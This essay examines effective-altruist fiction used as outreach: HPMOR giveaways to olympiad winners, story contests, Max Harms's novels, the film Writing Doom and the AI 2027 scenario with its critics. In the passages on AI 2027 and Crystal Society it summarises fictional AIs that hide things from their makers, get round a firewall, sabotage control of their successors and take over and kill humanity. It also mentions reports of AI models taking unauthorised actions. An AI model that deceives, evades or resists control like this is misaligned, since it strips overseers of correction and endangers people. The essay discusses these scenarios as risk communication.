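Neither side in the dispute worked out what the grant needed to achieve. We can do this roughly by counting only students who take up work on the long-term future because of the gift and would not otherwise have done so. Let V be the value of one such student, in dollars, after subtracting what it costs to employ them. Let C be the cost of the grant, p the chance that it causes a serious loss of reputation, and L the size of that loss. The number of students needed to break even is then

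n = (C + pL) / V

The table uses C = $28,000. For the right-hand column, I assume a 1% chance of a $10 million loss. That loss would be very large for a fund of this size, about fourteen times the unexpected $715,000 donation that led it to reopen applications that spring.

| Value of each student who changes course | Needed with no reputational risk | Needed with a 1% chance of losing $10 million |
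|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2.8 (1 in 230) | 12.8 (1 in 51) |
| $100,000 | 0.28 (1 in 2,300) | 1.28 (1 in 510) |
| $1 million | 0.028 (1 in 23,000) | 0.128 (1 in 5,100) |

Leaving aside reputational risk, the grant looks easy to justify. If an extra researcher is worth $100,000, the gift needs only a 28% chance of producing one. The same list of grants includes $30,000 for Alex Turner, who according to Harms is one of the researchers who took up this work largely because of HPMOR. The fund could try to find another such researcher for slightly less than it spent supporting Turner for a few months.

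But the 1% risk multiplies the required number by about 4.6. Suppose that a quarter of the 650 students read a good part of the book, that half of those would have read it anyway, and that one in 100 of the rest changes course. That gives about 0.81 people, worth about $81,000 at $100,000 each. The grant then has a net gain of $53,000 if there is no reputational risk, and a net loss of $47,000 if there is a 1% chance of the big loss. The break-even risk is about 0.5%. I don't think anyone can tell a 0.2% chance of a scandal from a 1% chance, so on these assumptions the calculation can't settle the dispute.

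The calculation is more useful for showing which disagreements matter. It hardly matters whether a copy costs $35 or $43, but the value placed on an extra researcher matters a great deal. Somebody who puts it at $1 million can accept quite a lot of ridicule. At $10,000, 0.8 extra researchers would be worth only $8,000, so a person with that view should probably have opposed the grant even if it carried no reputational risk.

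The defenders could object that I have left out their main aim, which was to improve the thinking of every student who read the book. The grant would also recover its $28,000 if the same 81 new readers each gained something worth $350 to the world. The critic could object that breaking even is too easy a test for a fund that promises to find the best uses of money. If the next application would have returned three times its cost, the HPMOR grant would have to do the same, and all the figures in the middle column would triple.

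### What became of the grant

The Long-Term Future Fund never paid for the books. According to the fund, a private donor took over the grant before CEA had decided whether to approve it. By then, the fund had already been ridiculed for the project.

There seems to be no public account of what happened next. Russia ran the 2020 olympiad remotely that September, with contestants sitting the papers in their own countries. Samin mistakenly wrote in 2025 that it had been cancelled, and that most of the money should therefore have gone back. The organisers could no longer hand out the two-kilogram prizes in St Petersburg, but they could have posted the books, so we can't tell from the change of format whether the students received them. The only reason for the gift was to influence the recipients' careers. Samin also doubted that Yagudin's team had any way of contacting them, and if so, nobody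 can now find out whether it did.

People also kept attributing the grant to the wrong project. In 2025 an EA Forum commenter accused Samin of taking the $28,000, giving away some free fan fiction and never following up. Samin had nothing to do with that money, but he had been giving away many copies of the same novel.

### The Russian distribution

In 2018, Samin launched a crowdfunding campaign to print HPMOR in Russian, and describes it as the most funded in Russian history. In their announcement, translated on prog.world as *We give the book “Harry Potter and the Methods of Rational Thinking”*, the organisers say they raised 11 million rubles, roughly $170,000 at the time. They printed 21,000 copies, each in three hardcover volumes. In *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*, Samin reports that 11,000 copies went to backers and asks readers what to do with the rest.

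He had begun sending copies to winners of Russian and international olympiads in December 2022. By August 2024 he and his volunteers had sent 1,400 to winners, more than 1,000 to public libraries and hundreds to students of computer science and machine learning, and they still had over 7,000 left.

The campaign raised about 520 rubles ($8) per printed copy. Samin put the average cost of delivery at around $5 in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* (2025). At $13 a copy, reaching 1,500 winners cost about $20,000, so Samin reached more than twice as many students as Yagudin had planned to, for less money. The money didn't come from EA donors, which avoided the criticism that it should have been spent on malaria nets. Every winner who got a copy had asked for one, but some had already read the book, so for them the gift may have done little beyond providing the campaign with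 their addresses.

Samin was also franker about his purpose. He hoped talented people would read the book, pass it on to friends, pick up "some EA-adjacent mindset and values", and then learn about EA from follow-up emails. He had first planned to translate the career guide *80,000 Hours* and give out both books together. But a new Russian law banned many mentions of LGBT people in books, and he wasn't sure HPMOR would stay legal, so he decided to send it out without waiting for the translation.

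There was little follow-up. In *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, Samin wrote that he had contact details for 1,500 recipients, including more than 60 medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. Those still at school had been emailed about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers, and a couple of them became fellows, but nothing else had been done with the contacts. He had no time to do more, and other Russian-speaking EAs were busy. He thought that for most Russian-speaking researchers who understood the risks, writing to these students would be a better use of an hour than technical alignment research.

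That may well be true. Printing, storing and posting the novels took years of work and millions of rubles, and the plan then stalled because there was nobody to write emails. A funder who believes that HPMOR mainly makes people easier to approach should also pay for someone to approach them.

One LessWrong commenter said the whole plan "screams 'cult tactic'" and asked whether EA was supposed to look for high-value people or high-value projects. Samin replied that he wanted capable people to learn about the problem and be able to work on it if they judged that they should. The olympiad medallists who joined the discussion disagreed. One saw no value in giving the novel to potential researchers and doubted that medallists were such a useful audience. Another, who had got into AI safety partly because of HPMOR ten years earlier, found the plan extremely reasonable.

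Samin says that nearly everyone of Russian origin who now works on AI safety got into it because of HPMOR. His claim is anecdotal, and he printed the book, but if it is even half true, the novel has mattered more in Russia than anywhere else. It also seems less embarrassing there. Well-known science writers and literary critics have endorsed it, and Samin says the country's largest broker once advertised it to celebrate the New Year.

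Samin asks recipients to fill in a feedback form some time after the books arrive, but he concedes that the long-term effect is hard to measure. High ratings would not solve this, because people who enjoyed a book are more likely to answer questions about it. If 300 of the 1,500 winners replied and gave HPMOR an average of nine out of ten, but the other 1,200 would have given it five, the true average would be 5.8. Even if everybody replied, the ratings would measure how much people liked the novel, not whether it influenced what they did later.

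What people do is better evidence. Samin later bought 1,500 Russian copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and offered them to 1,700 winners who had already received HPMOR. Within days he had sent out 173 printed copies and 43 electronic ones, so about 13% of the winners had accepted, which is quite a good response to an emailed offer. Some of them might have wanted the book even if they had not read HPMOR, though. Samin could check this by making the same offer to students who narrowly missed an olympiad prize and so did not qualify for the novel.

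## Story contests and self-published novels: who reads them

Yagudin and Samin gave away a novel that already had a readership. Others have offered prizes for new stories about the cause or written their own novels to promote it. If any part of the movement fits the description "weird creative writing club", it is these contests and novels.

### Three contests

The Centre for Effective Altruism held the EA Forum Creative Writing Contest in 2021. The organisers wanted stories and creative non-fiction that people could finish in one sitting and that might make them curious about effective altruism. HPMOR and similar fiction, by contrast, reveal their ideas over dozens of chapters. The centre contributed $10,000 in prize money and Owen Cotton-Barratt added $12,000, but a tie for second place raised the total awarded from the planned $22,000 to $24,000. The judges were Gertler, who ran the contest,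 the journalist Kelsey Piper, and the online fiction writers Alexander Wales, Daystar Eld and Alicorn.

The organisers gave Bostrom's "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005) as an example of the fiction they wanted. A dragon demands ten thousand people a day to eat. Over the centuries, people build railways to deliver the victims on time, and learned men explain that being eaten is part of what makes us human. Eventually engineers build a missile that kills the dragon, and the king regrets that they didn't start sooner. The dragon stands for ageing, as Bostrom explains at the end. In 2018 the YouTuber CGP Grey narrated an animated version that has millions of views. An openly didactic story by a philosopher can therefore reach a mass audience, but this one needed a narrator who already had a large following.

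Daystar Eld's *Announcing the AI Fables Writing Contest!* offered $3,000 in prizes in 2023 for stories of up to about 6,000 words that would help readers understand how AI might go wrong. The idea came from an earlier forum post, whose author wanted tales that people could tell around a fire on a winter's night, each with a brief lesson about AI. The contest drew between 33 and 40 entries, depending on how you count. A writing retreat that September produced about 21 more stories and scripts.

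The largest contest was the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, accepted work in any medium that explained what superintelligence is and how it might threaten humanity. The nine judges were less of an insider group and included the head of compliance for Google's hardware division and a communications strategist who had worked with the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. They scored entries on scientific accuracy, on how easily they could reach a wide audience and, most importantly, on how well they conveyed the risks.

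| | EA Forum contest | AI Fables | Superintelligence Imagined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Prize money awarded | $24,000 | $3,000 | $70,000 |
| Entries | "A lot", according to the organisers | 33 to 40 | More than 180 |
| Winner | "The Unweaving of a Beautiful Thing", a short story | "The King and the Golem", a fable | *Writing Doom*, a short film |
| First prize | $10,000 | $1,500 | $20,000 |

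Only three of the six winners in the 2024 contest were stories in the usual sense: a multimedia tale about a president's mysterious plan that requires many data centres, a graphic novel in which an astronaut talks to her ship's AI, and *Writing Doom*. The others were two explanatory videos and a set of magazine covers from the future.

### How far the winning stories travelled

"The Unweaving of a Beautiful Thing", by a writer who uses the name atb, opens with Death coming for a witch who has woven a spell to trap him. Authors were originally expected to post their contest entries publicly on the EA Forum, and under that rule atb might never have entered. A science fiction author objected that magazines treat any story a search engine can find as a reprint. Few magazines buy reprints, and those that do pay perhaps a seventh of the usual price. An author who entered and lost would have given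 up most of the chance to sell the story elsewhere.

Gertler suggested hiding the losing stories after the contest. Another commenter pointed out that authors submitting to magazines would still have to claim falsely that they had never published the story. So Gertler added a private entry form, and the story that won the $10,000 prize was submitted through it.

The form protected authors who lost, but the organisers published every winner on the forum, which made those stories much harder to sell to magazines, where strangers might have come across them. The organisers also had no firm plan for finding readers. They hoped to share the winners on social media and perhaps use some in introductory courses, but Gertler had left the centre by the time he announced the results, and he passed the details to his successor. One forum user guaranteed up to $1,500 towards recording a podcast of the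 stories.

Two years later, a writer who had finished in the top three commented on the AI Fables announcement that, by default, even winning stories "don't get a huge amount of circulation". The writer thought the real impact would come from a story that spread widely outside the movement. Because that was hard to achieve, they suggested it might be better to adapt something already popular, such as a well-liked tweet, into a story or video. By then they were spending most of their EA effort on Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that often adapts essays and stories from the EA and rationalist communities. Another commenter estimated that a few hundred people would watch a video they recommended on Twitter, but fewer than ten would read a short story, and suggested using the contest to find ideas for screenwriters.

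The 2023 winner, "The King and the Golem" by AI researcher Richard Ngo, is about how hard it is to justify trusting a person, a tool or a belief, and what is lost by trusting nothing. Rational Animations' *The King and the Golem* (2024) adapts the story almost word for word. The second-place story was not public when Daystar Eld announced the results.

The same few people keep appearing in different roles. Wales judged the first contest and took second prize in the next. Daystar Eld judged the first, ran the second, and later wrote an enthusiastic review of Max Harms's *Red Heart*. A prizewinner from the first contest went to work with the channel that animated the second contest's winning story. The group does look insular, though few outsiders have noticed it.

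### Writing Doom

Of the contest entries, Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom* has the best evidence of an outside audience. The 27-minute film is about television writers whose bosses want an artificial superintelligence as next season's villain. A new colleague with a doctorate in machine learning keeps explaining why the heroes would lose. Shepherd, a British filmmaker who mostly edits video for a living, told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that she set the film in a single room because she had no time for anything complicated. She rewatched *12 Angry Men* to see how a film about people talking round a table can hold an audience.

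She had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2018 and thought she understood the subject, but when she had a character suggest simply switching the AI off, she realised she wasn't sure why that wouldn't work. Whenever she had a doubt like this, she gave it to one of the sceptical writers and went to find the answer. This is one of the few documented cases of a story helping an insider to think, the last of the four purposes discussed at the start.

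One forum user put the film's views at 507,000. If the average viewer watched a third of it, people spent about 4.6 million minutes on it. The $20,000 grand prize works out to about four cents a view, or 228 minutes of viewing per dollar. Another user believed that Shepherd had spent less than $20,000 in cash, but her own time would add to the cost. A funder of the whole contest should also consider the $70,000 total, which gives 65 minutes per dollar from this film alone.

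Chen and Abramovitch report in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* that advertising an existing video on YouTube buys about eight minutes of viewing per dollar. They estimate that good AI safety channels get 150 to 300 minutes per dollar, after adjusting for the audience and the message. *Writing Doom* is in that range without any adjustment. The least reliable number behind the film's result is the share of it that people watched. A video maker who criticised the ranking said that viewers of his most popular podcasts watched only about 12% of them. At that rate, the film would drop to 82 minutes per dollar, which is still about ten times as many as advertising buys.

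No such figures exist for "The Unweaving of a Beautiful Thing", but if a reader spends 20 minutes on the story, it would need 114,000 readers for its $10,000 prize to match the film's 228 minutes per dollar. Effective altruism has only tens of thousands of participants, so the story would fall short even if all of them had read it. "The King and the Golem" cost only $1,500 in prize money and would need about 17,000 readers. The animation may well have reached more people than that, but animation is expensive. Rational Animations has spent about $4.4 million in total, and Chen and Abramovitch do not say how much of it went on this video.

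*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that minutes of viewing are a poor measure if the aim is to get people to act. A non-fiction video by the YouTuber Siliconversations, which urged viewers throughout to email their representatives, led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views. Shepherd instead wanted the film to be worth watching even for people who came away no more interested in AI.

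Two bloggers give some idea of who watched *Writing Doom*. In *Artificial Super Intelligence*, devitoska (2025) came across the film in a YouTube feed, watched it to the end and recommended it to anyone interested in the topic, whatever their background. Pluimers (2025) recommended it on a programming blog, in a post also titled *Writing Doom*, and copied out comments from other viewers. One had worked in machine learning since long before the current boom and was delighted to see the arguments made "with comedy and wit". Another was studying for a degree in the subject. Pluimers took from the film that people might not recognise a superintelligence or agree to shut it down, but doubted that anyone would build one in his lifetime.

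The film reached strangers and conveyed its ideas fairly well, but many of the strangers we can identify work with computers. Schneider-Mayerson's climate readers were likewise mostly worried already. In Shepherd's next film, a girl befriends an AI at her father's company. In a post about it, *Seat at the Table*, she asks people to show the film to friends who know little about AI and report back. She says a film's effect is always hard to gauge, especially on people like that. She also thinks that stories about AI, including her own, tend to be so gloomy that they discourage people, and she plans to make a film in which preventing disaster is attractive.

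### Max Harms's novels

Harms's first AI novel, *Crystal Society*, takes place in 2039. Several minds share the body of a robot called Socrates, and each has one goal, such as safety, knowledge or growth. They bargain over what the robot does and hide from its makers that it has more than one mind. The narrator, Face, wants every human to adore her. Harms put the book online for free and did very little to promote it.

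In *Red Heart* (2025), an AI expert called Chen Bai spies for the CIA in a secret Chinese laboratory and grows close to Yunna, the first AI with general human abilities. Harms thought this novel might have broader appeal, so he approached literary agents, but few were interested. One told him that a white man writing about China would struggle to find a publisher, that he would probably need a Chinese co-author, and that even if things went well the book might not be in shops until 2027. Harms thought that was far too slow for a novel about AI and published it himself.

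*Crystal Society* has 815 ratings on the book review site Goodreads, with an average of 4.1 out of five. *Red Heart* had 43 by May 2026, six months after it came out, with an average of 4.3. If one reader in 20 leaves a rating, *Crystal Society* has had about 16,300 readers and *Red Heart* about 860. If each novel also took 1,500 hours to write, as assumed earlier, Harms spent about five and a half minutes per reader on the first book and an hour and three-quarters per reader on the second. The first figure is excellent. The second will improve as more people find the book, but so far Harms could have reached as many people in the same time by talking to them one at a time.

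One commenter credited the Crystal trilogy with their concern about AI and said it had helped them grasp the difference between a mind that is faster than ours and one that is better in kind. If five such readers changed careers and did useful safety work, or about one in 3,000 of *Crystal Society*'s estimated readers, the book would have been a very good use of its author's evenings.

Other readers liked the book but took something else from it. A neuroscientist on Goodreads praised it as the most realistic AI story she had read. A Bulgarian reviewer cited Freud in discussing what it reveals about the unconscious. Another reader couldn't help thinking about how her own brain works. None of these reviews mentions any danger from AI. A narrator who bargains with her siblings and wants people to like her may be too sympathetic to frighten anybody. If so, the quality that makes the novel enjoyable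 also makes its warning easy to miss for people who didn't already know about it.

*Red Heart* has had much less outside attention. The advance praise on NetGalley's page, *Red Heart* (2025), comes from four people who work in AI and one translator. On Goodreads, several reviewers work in AI safety or write for the rationalist community. In a review also titled *Red Heart* (2025), the blogger Bayesian Investor compared the novel to an early James Bond film with more intellectual sophistication. A much more critical reader found the hero's motives unbelievable and complained that the plot would hardly change without the AI.

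*Crystal Society* also owes part of its audience to the community, since the podcast that recorded HPMOR as an audiobook later recorded two-thirds of the novel. *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It*, written by a fan of both novels, cites their obscurity as evidence against the theory that good work rises to the top. That may be right, but good work also needs marketing, which Harms told commenters on his essay is the hard part now that self-publishing is easy. In *Red Heart is Now Available*, he asked his subscribers to leave reviews and tell their friends, but those friends are probably more likely than most people to have heard of AI safety already.

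### When a story turns into a lecture

AI Fables asked for stories that "don't moralize at readers", but its announcement also listed more than a dozen ideas that entrants might convey, with names like "reward misspecification" and "instrumental convergence". It is hard to convey such ideas without moralizing. One commenter suggested that a good fable would be accessible to everyone, like Yudkowsky's story about creatures who sort pebbles into correct heaps. Another said that story took too many ideas for granted, and that an author should create a situation in which readers can see for themselves what a "utility maximizer" is instead of using the term.

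Shepherd had this problem with the "treacherous turn", the idea that an AI might behave well while it is weak and turn on people once it is strong. A week before filming, a second expert read her script and told her that without this idea the rest was interesting but not worrying. She added a speech about a five-year-old who inherits a billion-dollar company and has to hire a chief executive. She thought the speech was the most obviously shoehorned-in part, and admitted that her machine learning character still lectures a little. But one of the viewers Pluimers quoted called it "a fantastic analogy".

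The other characters' interest in the speech probably helps, because they have to understand the villain before they can write their season of television. In *Crystal Society*, Harms spends many pages on how the AI gets round a firewall, though few readers need to know how a firewall works to enjoy what happens next. One reader complained of "excruciating detail" and thought a decent editor could have cut the 559-page book to 250.

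*Red Heart* has the opposite weakness. Bayesian Investor read it mainly for its treatment of corrigibility, which he describes as roughly an AI's obedience. He thought the story showed quite well how this might work, but without enough detail to replace technical writing. That seems a reasonable trade for a thriller, since too much detail could make people stop reading, and those who want more can look it up.

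A failed story also wastes more than a failed essay. A commenter on Harms's essay said that most educated people can write a readable essay because they practise every day in emails, but that bad fiction is "excruciating". Readers can skim a dull essay for its conclusion, but they get almost nothing from skimming a dull story, because the point depends on caring what happens to the characters.

A well-told fable can teach an outdated lesson. The forum post that inspired AI Fables recommended stories about genies, who do exactly what you ask rather than what you want. One commenter, who had written about such genies himself, warned against using them now. He argued that they made sense when it seemed that people might be able to give a superintelligence precise orders, but that with current methods nobody can reliably give one any particular goal. Another commenter thought the genies were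 still useful. A fable that people remember and retell is much harder to correct than an essay, whose author can add a note at the top.

Shepherd's more basic worry, she told the podcast, is that a fiction film with a message "just feels like propaganda", even when she believes the message, because she knows she could make an equally good film arguing that AI risk doesn't matter. The interviewer replied that viewers who look into the arguments behind *Writing Doom* will find some substance. That answers the charge of dishonesty, but it also implies that viewers can't judge from the film alone whether its argument is sound.

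### Ridicule and lost work

None of the three contests seems to have attracted outside ridicule. The plan to give HPMOR to mathematics medallists did, although its budget was only slightly larger than the 2021 prize fund. It is normal for a magazine or charity to run a short story contest, and few outsiders would have heard of these three.

*Crystal Society* is a better test of whether obscurity protects a strange book. It includes sex between a human and a robot, which one Goodreads reviewer gives as a reason for loving the book and another as a reason for disliking its second half. Its author now works for MIRI, the organisation Yudkowsky co-founded. A hostile reporter could make a lot of this, but none seems to have done so. *Writing Doom* comes closest to being an exception to the rule that only successful stories are risky, since it reached hundreds of thousands of viewers without any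 obvious harm. Shepherd was nervous about how it would look, and almost added a note to the actors admitting that the script sounded a bit weird. In the finished film, the sceptics make that objection themselves and get some of the laughs.

The contests took little money from other work. Together they paid $97,000 in prizes, about 11% of what the Long-Term Future Fund granted in its April 2019 round. The entrants' time was probably worth more than the prizes. If each of the 180 entries to the 2024 contest took 50 hours, people spent 9,000 hours on them, for less than $8 an hour in prize money. But most of the winners were artists, video makers and writers, who would otherwise have made something else. Ngo's hours were more valuable to the field, since he could have spent them on research. The most valuable resource that any of the contests used may have been an hour of Yoshua Bengio's time.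 Bengio is among the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the maker of a winning video that interviewed him believed that he would probably not have taken part without the competition.

### Newer contests and courses

In a week-long project for a writing course in December 2024, AI researcher Alyssia Jovellanos suggested that solutions to AI alignment problems might first appear in science fiction. She argued that fiction writers have to deal with messy human details that might never come up in code reviews or mathematical proofs. She later founded the AI Safety Fiction Writing Intensive, a course that explores AI safety through stories.

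One commenter on AI Fables had asked why no one offered prizes for stories about futures that people might want. In *Forget Saving the World. Tell Us What 'Better' Looks Like*, Schroeder describes a 2026 contest that does, the $5,000 Protopian Prize, which he helps to judge. It is for unpublished stories in which practical steps make the world somewhat better, and one of its two categories is about AI.

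Another 2026 contest was for fiction written by AI. The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* gives a literary critic's early impression that the stories are not slop but not especially good either, which he says is also true of much human fiction. ChatGPT rated them very highly. If a model can write a passable fable in a minute, paying people to write more makes even less sense than it did in 2021, when there were already more stories than readers.

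One of Jovellanos's co-founders, Jenny Williams, already knew how to reach those readers. St. Martin's Press published her novel *The Atlas of Forgotten Places*, and she sold "A Short Future History of Whales", a novelette about an AI catastrophe, to the science fiction magazine *Analog*.

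## AI 2027: a story presented as a forecast

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within weeks of its release on 3 April 2025, probably about a thousand times as many as have read *Red Heart*. *AI 2027* has a plot, a menacing AI and two endings, but its authors offered it as a prediction and invited people to bet against it. Readers have argued since then about whether to treat it as a story or research.

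### How the team wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had published a similar piece in 2021. "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of the near future, grew out of an online writing workshop where other participants wrote ordinary stories with characters. In it he foresaw American controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason step by step, all more than a year before ChatGPT. The blogger Scott Alexander remarks in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the publication date might take the piece for a slightly garbled history.

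OpenAI hired Kokotajlo, but he resigned in 2024, partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, to write the sequel. The forecaster Eli Lifland and the former MIRI researcher Thomas Larsen joined him full-time, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, joined part-time. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, they built the website with Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong.

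*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) begins in mid-2025 with AI assistants that bungle simple errands. A fictional American company called OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that can help with AI research, and each new model speeds up work on the next. In early 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model. By the end of that year the AIs have gone from automating programming to superintelligence, but they have also developed goals nobody intended. Researchers notice signs that Agent-4, the latest model, is sabotaging attempts to control its successors. Someone leaks a memo about this to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

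If the committee keeps racing, AIs eventually run both the American and Chinese economies. They build robots that build more robots, and arrange a treaty between the two countries that serves only the AIs. In 2030, once they no longer need people, they kill nearly everyone with a bioweapon. If the committee slows down, OpenBrain spends a few months on a safer design, which happens to work. Humanity survives, though a small group may hold great power.

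The team wrote one period at a time and played war games when they weren't sure what came next. They ran about 25 of these games and collected comments from more than 100 people. One game is a clear example of storytelling helping insiders to think. The players asked their superhuman AIs for a reliable lie detector, which let American and Chinese leaders check that the other side was keeping to a treaty. The president also used it to test people's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun, in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction*, that the team hadn't been thinking about lie detectors until then.

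Alexander volunteered to make the result readable and rewrote several drafts, including the last. The other authors joke in the foreword that the fun parts are his and the boring parts are theirs. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that Alexander spent much less time on the project than anyone else but probably contributed a great deal to its success.

The team also published forecasts of computing power, AI goals, security and the speed of progress. Lifland says the story was roughly written to fit the forecasts of computing power and AI goals. But the forecasts of when AI would automate programming, and how quickly superintelligence would follow, came later and mostly explained what the team already thought. They changed the story very little, because moving it to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting.

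### What the readers did with it

Lifland and his coauthors hoped to reach a wide audience, and he put the response at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* lists appearances on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and talks at Harvard and OpenAI. About 166,000 people watched one interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander. Video makers retold the story on YouTube, where one version had millions of views by that summer. The visitor count doesn't measure how many people reached either ending, since a visitor could have left after the first page.

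Vice President JD Vance has claimed to have read AI 2027, according to Gary Marcus in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. The story has Vance winning the 2028 presidential election. Kokotajlo told Sun that this was only the team's best guess after asking people in Washington, and that readers shouldn't make much of it.

There is little evidence that the story changed policy, though it probably helped Kokotajlo get politicians to listen to him. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he tells a subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley that AI companies are racing to automate their own research. The following month he appeared before the New York City Council alongside Alex Turner, one of the researchers whom Harms credits to HPMOR. But dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026) reports that this hearing followed disclosures about AI models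 taking unauthorised actions online. Politicians would have wanted to hear from a former OpenAI employee at that point even if he had never written a story.

The effect on public opinion is also hard to find. *AI 2027* predicted that by 2027 about 4% of people would name AI when the polling company Gallup asked for the country's most important problem. It treated this low figure as realistic because climate change had recently scored 1%. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that public concern was the forecast's biggest error so far, because the survey result hadn't moved at all. The poll would miss a modest effect, since someone can be quite worried about AI and still name the cost of living, but the story clearly hadn't made AI most voters' main concern.

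Lifland thinks that many people are now entering AI safety because of *AI 2027*, and that they probably have a clearer picture of the danger than people who arrive by other routes, though he gave no figures. He was disappointed that it inspired so little other writing. The team had offered prizes for alternative scenarios and received about 15, most of them poor, according to Kokotajlo. More alternatives would have made this scenario harder to mistake for the only possible future.

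### Whether the storytelling does the persuading

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies' promises, called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He meant this partly as praise and suggested that Netflix option it, but he objected that readers find the story convincing because of how it is told. With help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, he identified several of its techniques. The story combines a worried president, as in a thriller, with the graphs and citations of a scientific paper, a mixture he compared to Michael Crichton's novels. It explains only vaguely how the AIs improve by leaps. When it reaches Agent-3, the scene moves to politics, and readers learn about the model from a briefing to the president.

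These techniques would be fine in a novel, where a writer can skip the engineering, but the engineering is what readers of a forecast most need to judge. After reading about the president's reaction to Agent-3, they may forget to ask whether anybody could build it.

Marcus also tried to show how unlikely the story is by supposing that it depends on eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance, which gives a probability of about four in 100 billion. That result depends heavily on the 5% figure. If each development has a 50% chance, the probability is one in 256, and at 80% it is about one in six. The developments also aren't independent, since an AI that has automated research would make most of the later ones more likely.

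Kokotajlo agrees with Marcus that the chance of exactly these events is extremely small. But Kokotajlo thinks many other routes lead to a broadly similar outcome, whereas Marcus thinks that if any step fails or comes late, the whole sequence is delayed or fails. A single story can't show which of them is right, because it follows only one route. Yet each added detail makes the story feel more real, which is consistent with Harms's discussion of the conjunction fallacy.

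Choosing the most likely event at every point can leave a story with too few surprises. Suppose a surprising event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the likelier outcome will never include it, yet it has about a 52% chance of happening within two years (1 − 0.97<sup>24</sup>). Lifland said that the team tried to allow for this and perhaps should have included more surprises, but that each one would have given critics something else to call absurd.

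At least one event in AI 2027 may owe more to the plot than to the forecast. Wei Dai, a regular commenter on LessWrong, asked why Agent-4 does nothing when the humans catch it and lock its copies out of their shared memory. A superhuman AI that handles the company's security should have seen this coming. Kokotajlo called this a good objection, which he had considered before publication. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but weak at office politics, or that the committee might have acted too quickly. He also conceded that readers could count the objection against the slowdown ending as a whole. Humans survive in that ending partly because Agent-4 does nothing, which looks a little like the good-story bias that Bostrom described.

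In *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction*, the linguist Emily Bender (2025) criticizes *AI 2027* more harshly, calling it "dishonest or disguised fan fiction" because it is presented as serious policy advice. Writers of fan fiction can leave a lot unexplained because their readers already know the world. Bender argues that *AI 2027* makes sense only to people who already know the imagined future developed by Bostrom and others, and that its authors are so deep in this fandom that they probably don't notice. She stresses that fan fiction itself can be excellent.

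AI 2027 doesn't disguise very much. It calls itself a scenario, says it is one of many possible futures, and tells readers who wrote the fun parts. Bender's point about borrowed assumptions is a stronger criticism. The story needs its AIs to develop a particular set of goals, and Lifland recalled giving those goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. People who have read about AI safety for years will recognise the idea, but a newcomer may not realise that these goals are one guess among several.

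Others complain that the story is really advocacy. Sun, who likes the format but doubts many of the predictions, summarised critics' argument that the authors use their credentials to make doom look inevitable and play down what people can do about it. Kokotajlo told her that most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, but that he was honestly trying to guess what would happen. The foreword also says that the scenario is not a recommendation.

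I see no reason to doubt that this was the intention, but readers still come to a single big choice, and one option kills nearly everyone. It is hard to read that without concluding that the company should slow down. Lifland said they wrote two endings partly to avoid seeming overconfident and partly to appeal to a wider range of readers. They also tried to write an ending in which humanity needed much longer than a few months to make AI safe, but couldn't find a realistic way for governments to agree to take that long. The hopeful ending therefore relies on luck, which probably makes it a weaker case for slowing down than a campaigner would have written.

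The extinction scene causes a similar problem. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everybody below 50%, and says that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote it. He thinks AIs that powerful could keep humans alive with relatively few resources, and might care about them slightly. But "AI kills everyone in 2030" is the most quotable part of the story, so most readers will remember a detail that the authors thought was about as likely as not.

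Marcus believes the fear this produces will backfire. AI companies want investors to think superintelligence is near, so a frightening story about it is free marketing. A plot about Chinese theft also helps anyone who wants America to race faster. He doesn't offer evidence that the story changed investment or policy, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already predicted human-level AI within five years. The worry about China is more convincing, because a politician could easily remember the theft and forget the ending. Marcus is wrong, though, to say that AI 2027 never considers working with China. Both endings include a deal between the two countries, although by then AIs play a large part in making it.

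### The model beside the story

The critic known as titotal, a computational physicist, planned to ignore *AI 2027* until its predictions failed. But the story kept spreading, so titotal examined the calculations behind its predicted date for AI that could replace human programmers.

One version of the model follows the length of task that an AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The AI starts with tasks of 15 minutes. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is

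4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

An AI on this curve therefore takes less than four years to become able to do tasks of unlimited length, however short the tasks it can do at the start. Peter Johnson, who had noticed the problem earlier, joked that even a sloth with an abacus would reach human-level intelligence within a few years.

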